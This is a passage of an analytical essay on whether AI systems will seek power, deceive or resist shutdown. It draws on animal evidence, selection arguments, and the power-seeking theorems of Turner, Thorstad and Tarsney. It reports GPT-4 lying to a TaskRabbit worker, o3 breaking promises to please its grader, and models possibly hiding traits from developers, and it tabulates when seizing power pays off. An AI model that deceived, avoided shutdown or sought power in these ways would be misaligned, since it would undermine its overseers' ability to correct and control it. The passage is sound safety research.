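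Mitchell makes a good point against the idea that every intelligent agent pursues its task regardless of the consequences. People have many goals, and most of them are reasons not to seize the world's resources to get a coffee. Di Paolo may be right about what it takes to care, but Russell's robot would block the off switch whether or not it cared in Di Paolo's sense.

### Natural selection or domestication

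Zador and LeCun's argument also assumes that AI does not undergo natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it already does. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and spread better than others, and the successful ones pass on their traits. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three because designs vary, companies and armies prefer the ones that perform best, and developers copy what works.

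Hendrycks expects this competition to favor selfish systems, which spread themselves with little regard for people. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will tend to perform better. Companies that insist on the stricter rule may lose to those that don't. AI generations could also be very short, leaving time for a lot of selection.

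In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Many dogs are meek and obedient because people often killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy and which to discard, they say, AI is domesticated, and there is no general reason to expect it to become selfish. They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral" by copying themselves and competing for computing power without supervision.

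They also argue that commercial competition doesn't necessarily make a technology dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety and regulators demanded it. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and its developers understand its workings poorly. But breeders produced docile animals while knowing even less about genes than developers know about AI.

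Domestication is probably the better description of current AI development, but it offers less protection than it seems to. Mitri and colleagues fully controlled which of their robots reproduced, but selecting for feeding also produced concealment. A breeder who selects for one trait also gets whatever else helps to produce it. Boudry and Friederich partly acknowledge this when they say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have also bred fighting dogs. But the robots are more worrying than the fighting dogs, because nobody was trying to breed concealment.

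A model that understood the selection process might also hide traits that its developers would remove. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would need selfish aims before it had a reason to hide them, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is true of selfishness, but a model with any goal that its developers dislike would have the same reason to hide it, and an error in training could produce such a goal.

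Boudry and Friederich set instrumental convergence aside as a separate argument. Boudry addresses it in a 2026 essay for Human Progress, *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, arguing that the thesis relies too heavily on an analogy with evolved organisms. He maintains that properly designed AI systems have conditional goals under outside control, so they need not develop ambitions of their own. But Russell's coffee robot example doesn't depend on that analogy, and the dispute is over whether developers can reliably design such goals.

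### Selected drives and reasoned means

A drive that selection built and a means that an agent works out for itself can look identical until circumstances change. A drive may persist after it stops being useful, as one seemed to in the coal tits that hid bitter peanuts. An agent that has worked out a means should give it up once it no longer helps, as the coffee robot would stop guarding its off switch after delivering the coffee. Such an agent can also use a means the first time it would help, without any earlier reward for doing so.

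Reinforcement learning could produce drives much as natural selection does. Suppose collecting spare resources raised a model's score on thousands of different training tasks. Training would strengthen whatever in the model led it to collect them, which might be a simple tendency to want more. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists this as a possible result of training a hypothetical future system. The system could come to value knowledge, power or resources because they were correlated with reward in training, and keep pursuing them in new settings where they no longer were. An instrumental goal would then become a final one, as seems to have happened with hiding food in scrub-jays.

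Training could also produce an agent that arrives at the same behavior by reasoning. A model that has learned to plan can apply that skill to a goal it acquired elsewhere, and its plans may include gathering extra resources even if training never rewarded it for doing so. Developers who checked only which behaviors training had rewarded would not predict this.

The two routes are hard to tell apart from an AI's behavior in training. The behavioral selection model predicts an AI's motives based on which ones would lead to behavior that training reinforces. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that motives that produce identical behavior in training can have radically different results once the system is in use. The paper also acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out how reflection and deliberation might change an AI's motives, which is how reasoned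 means would arise.

The late version of o3 was much more likely to break its promise when it believed that the grader would reward this. This suggests more than a fixed tendency to deceive, though a learned habit of doing whatever the grader seems to reward would produce the same result. Experimenters could better distinguish reasoning from habit by making a behavior useless in a way that the model could discover only by reasoning, then checking whether the behavior stops.

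Animals provide much better evidence about drives than about means chosen by reasoning. They show which habits selection tends to favor, and training may favor similar habits if it rewards similar things. The evidence that animals work out instrumental goals is thin, resting on cases such as Santino's hay heap, and is a poor guide to how often a much better planner would work out such goals.

### What a language model inherits from people

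Humans are primates, so a language model that learns deception from human writing has acquired a primate behavior. Its deception therefore doesn't count as another independent origin alongside those in monkeys and cuttlefish. The case resembles homology, although the model inherits the behavior through text instead of genes.

GPT-4's excuse to the TaskRabbit worker, that it had poor eyesight, is a likely example. Quanta Magazine points out that the internet is full of accounts of people with impaired vision struggling to solve the puzzles websites use to block bots. The researchers had told the model to pose as a person named Mary Brown. Poor eyesight is a likely reason for a person to need help with such a puzzle, so a system that produces likely text could give that excuse without having discovered that deception is useful.

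Language models are trained on overlapping texts, and their developers borrow one another's methods, so deception in ten models doesn't count as ten independent origins. Boudry and Friederich note that ideas also pass between companies, which makes lines of descent hard to trace. Biologists can use a family tree to correct for shared ancestry, but nobody has a clear family tree of AI systems.

But inheritance doesn't explain everything a model does. The early and late versions of o3 came from the same training run, so they presumably learned from the same human text, yet the late version was more inclined to side with its grader. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened a tendency the model may have inherited from people. The closest biological comparison is parallel evolution, which is some evidence of a general pressure, though weaker evidence than convergence.

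Mitri and colleagues' robots are better evidence of an independent origin, since their first genes were random. But they only concealed food, in an arena designed to make them compete. Stronger evidence would be a system that learned to mislead others without any human text and without its designers setting up a conflict. Short of that, developers could remove descriptions of deception from a model's training text and test whether reinforcement learning still produced deception. Removing them all would be difficult, because deception appears in so much of what people write.

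### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Mathematics might provide clean evidence about AI even if animals and language models don't. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about agents that collect as much reward as possible. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) explains the theorem and argues that it is too weak to support fears of an AI takeover.

The agent in the theorem moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward. The theorem compares two moves, the first of which opens up all the possibilities that the second does, or an exact copy of them with different states, and perhaps more. If the agent can't reach either set of possibilities by some other move, then for any assignment of rewards to the states, the first move is best in at least as many shuffles of those rewards as the second.

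For example, suppose a robot can switch itself off forever or enter a room with two resting places and stay at either one. Only the ending is rewarded, and the three possible endings have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Switching off has the highest reward in two of the six possible assignments, and entering the room is best in the other four. With ten resting places and 11 different rewards, switching off would be best in only one of every 11 assignments.

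Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a state by the reward it could expect to collect from there, averaged over the goals it might have. An agent tends to have more power in states with more options, and being switched off leaves it no options. They conclude that agents of this kind would generally avoid being switched off. They also conjecture that agents that care enough about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

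Thorstad distinguishes three claims that writers often run together. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help with many different goals. The second is that many intelligent agents will actually pursue those things. The third, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", is that these agents will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument that AI will seize power needs the third claim, and Thorstad holds that the theorem doesn't establish it. If an AI wanted to disempower people, having a reason to avoid being switched off might explain why it would be hard to stop, but it wouldn't explain why the AI wanted to disempower them.

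He also shows how much the result depends on counting states. He replaces the robot's off state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states where the robot does harmless things such as counting sheep and which it can never leave. With two resting places in the room and 100 states in Dreamland, the best state would be in Dreamland in 100 of every 102 shuffles. If real agents followed this arithmetic, developers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead see that the ways of counting sheep are much alike, then we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

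Thorstad's last objection is the most damaging. An agent acts on the goals it has, so the other ways its rewards could be shuffled don't affect its behavior. Shuffling Thorstad's own values could make him prefer robbing an old lady to helping her across the street, but that doesn't show he was ever likely to turn out that way. How a trained AI is likely to behave depends on which goals training tends to produce, and the theorem doesn't model training.

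This objection leaves open what training does produce. Thorstad is fairly optimistic, partly because language models understand moral reasons well. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up cancer research, and it said no and explained why. But a good answer in conversation is weak evidence of how a model will act, as o3's broken promises illustrate.

Turner later said that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" on power-seeking theorems. He blamed the popular idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximize reward. The theorems still hold for agents that do try to maximize reward.

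Thorstad's distinction also applies to the animal evidence. Food storing in birds, mammals and insects is good evidence for the first claim, that resources are useful to many kinds of agent. It also gives some support to the second, because hoarders do gather resources, if we count drives as well as reasoned means. It does not support the third. In Brodin and colleagues' model, a bird stops storing food when storing another item would do it more harm than good, and no animal seems to gather without limit.

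### Power that is nearly within reach

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a modest version of instrumental convergence, partly in reply to Thorstad's critique in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He drops Turner's assumption that an agent adds up rewards over time and requires only that it choose whatever gives the best expected result by its own goals. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes.

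Tarsney proves that an agent whose goals we know nothing about is more likely to choose one situation over another if the first offers everything the second does and something more. For example, an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died, but it can also do other things. Survival is therefore a convergent instrumental goal in at least this sense.

Most real choices are less clear-cut, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to prefer. His proof holds for three or more outcomes, and an example with four shows why. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to one-half and leaves the others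 at one-sixth each.

An agent that likes three of the four outcomes and hates the other should choose A, which always gives it an outcome it likes. B does so only five times out of six. An agent that likes just one outcome should choose B, which gives it that outcome half the time, compared with a third of the time for A. Which option gives more useful power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes the agent likes.

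This problem is smaller when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other situation could serve any goal better. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining it. He expects it to be much less predictive in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things an agent may want.

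Suppose an agent can try to seize power but will have no chance of achieving its goal if it fails. If p is the probability of failure, the attempt is worthwhile when (1 − p) times the agent's chance of achieving the goal with power is greater than its chance without power.

| Situation | Chance without more power | Chance with more power | Attempt pays if risk of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
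| Near-absolute power within reach | 10 percent | 90 percent | 89 percent |
| Many strong rivals remain | 10 percent | 15 percent | 33 percent |
| Already likely to succeed | 85 percent | 90 percent | 6 percent |

The last row shows why an agent that is already doing well may leave power alone even if almost total control is available.

For his argument, Tarsney assumes that we know nothing about an agent's goals, but he doesn't claim that developers will produce goals at random. They may give AI systems goals that make power unattractive to the systems, or that make it harmless for them to have power. He also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If a group of friends will all accept whatever pizza any one of them suggests, each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

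Animals nearly always have rivals, so on Tarsney's view we should expect what they pursue to vary with their circumstances. But such variation is no evidence against his claim about near-absolute power, because no animal has been in a position to gain that much power.

### What more animal cases cannot decide

Even a perfectly consistent animal record would leave open whether all agents with goals tend to gather resources, or only those with rivals. Deceiving someone or forming a coalition requires other agents by definition, but an agent could gather resources alone.

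Bayes' rule shows why evidence from animals cannot settle this question. To apply the rule, we multiply the initial probability of each explanation by the probability of what we saw if that explanation were true, then rescale the results so they add up to 100 percent. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose resource gathering has three possible explanations: any goal-seeker tends to do it, only goal-seekers with rivals tend to do it, or it is an accident of particular lineages. We give these initial probabilities of 30, 30 and 40 percent. The probability that a lineage with rivals gathers resources is 70 percent under each of the first two explanations and 20 percent under the third.

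We then study five independent lineages, all with rivals, and find gathering in four. The first two explanations each give this pattern a probability of 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or about 0.072. The third gives it 0.2⁴ × 0.8, or about 0.0013. The "accident" explanation falls from 40 percent to about 1 percent, but the other two remain tied at 49.4 percent each. Fifty more lineages with rivals would leave them tied, because both explanations give each possible result the same probability.

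Observing an agent without rivals could break the tie. Suppose the probability that such an agent gathers resources is 70 percent under the first explanation, 10 percent under the second and 20 percent under the third. The table shows how observing one such agent would change the probability of each explanation.

| Explanation | At first | After five lineages | If the agent without rivals gathers | If it does not |
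|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any goal-seeker gathers | 30.0% | 49.4% | 87.0% | 24.6% |
| Only goal-seekers with rivals gather | 30.0% | 49.4% | 12.4% | 73.8% |
| Accident of particular lineages | 40.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 1.6% |

No animal can serve as an example of intelligence without a history of competition. Natural selection works because some individuals leave more descendants than others, so every lineage has competed. Even a fox that grows up alone on an island with plenty of food has the habits of ancestors that had to compete for it.

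An artificial agent could provide a better test, provided it learned from scratch instead of from human text. Researchers would have to run it long enough for stored resources to be useful, with no other agent that could take them and no overseer who might switch it off, since an overseer with different aims is a kind of rival. Then they would train a second agent in the same world with a rival added. If both agents gathered far more than their tasks required, that would support the "any goal-seeker" explanation. If only the second did, competition would be the more likely cause.
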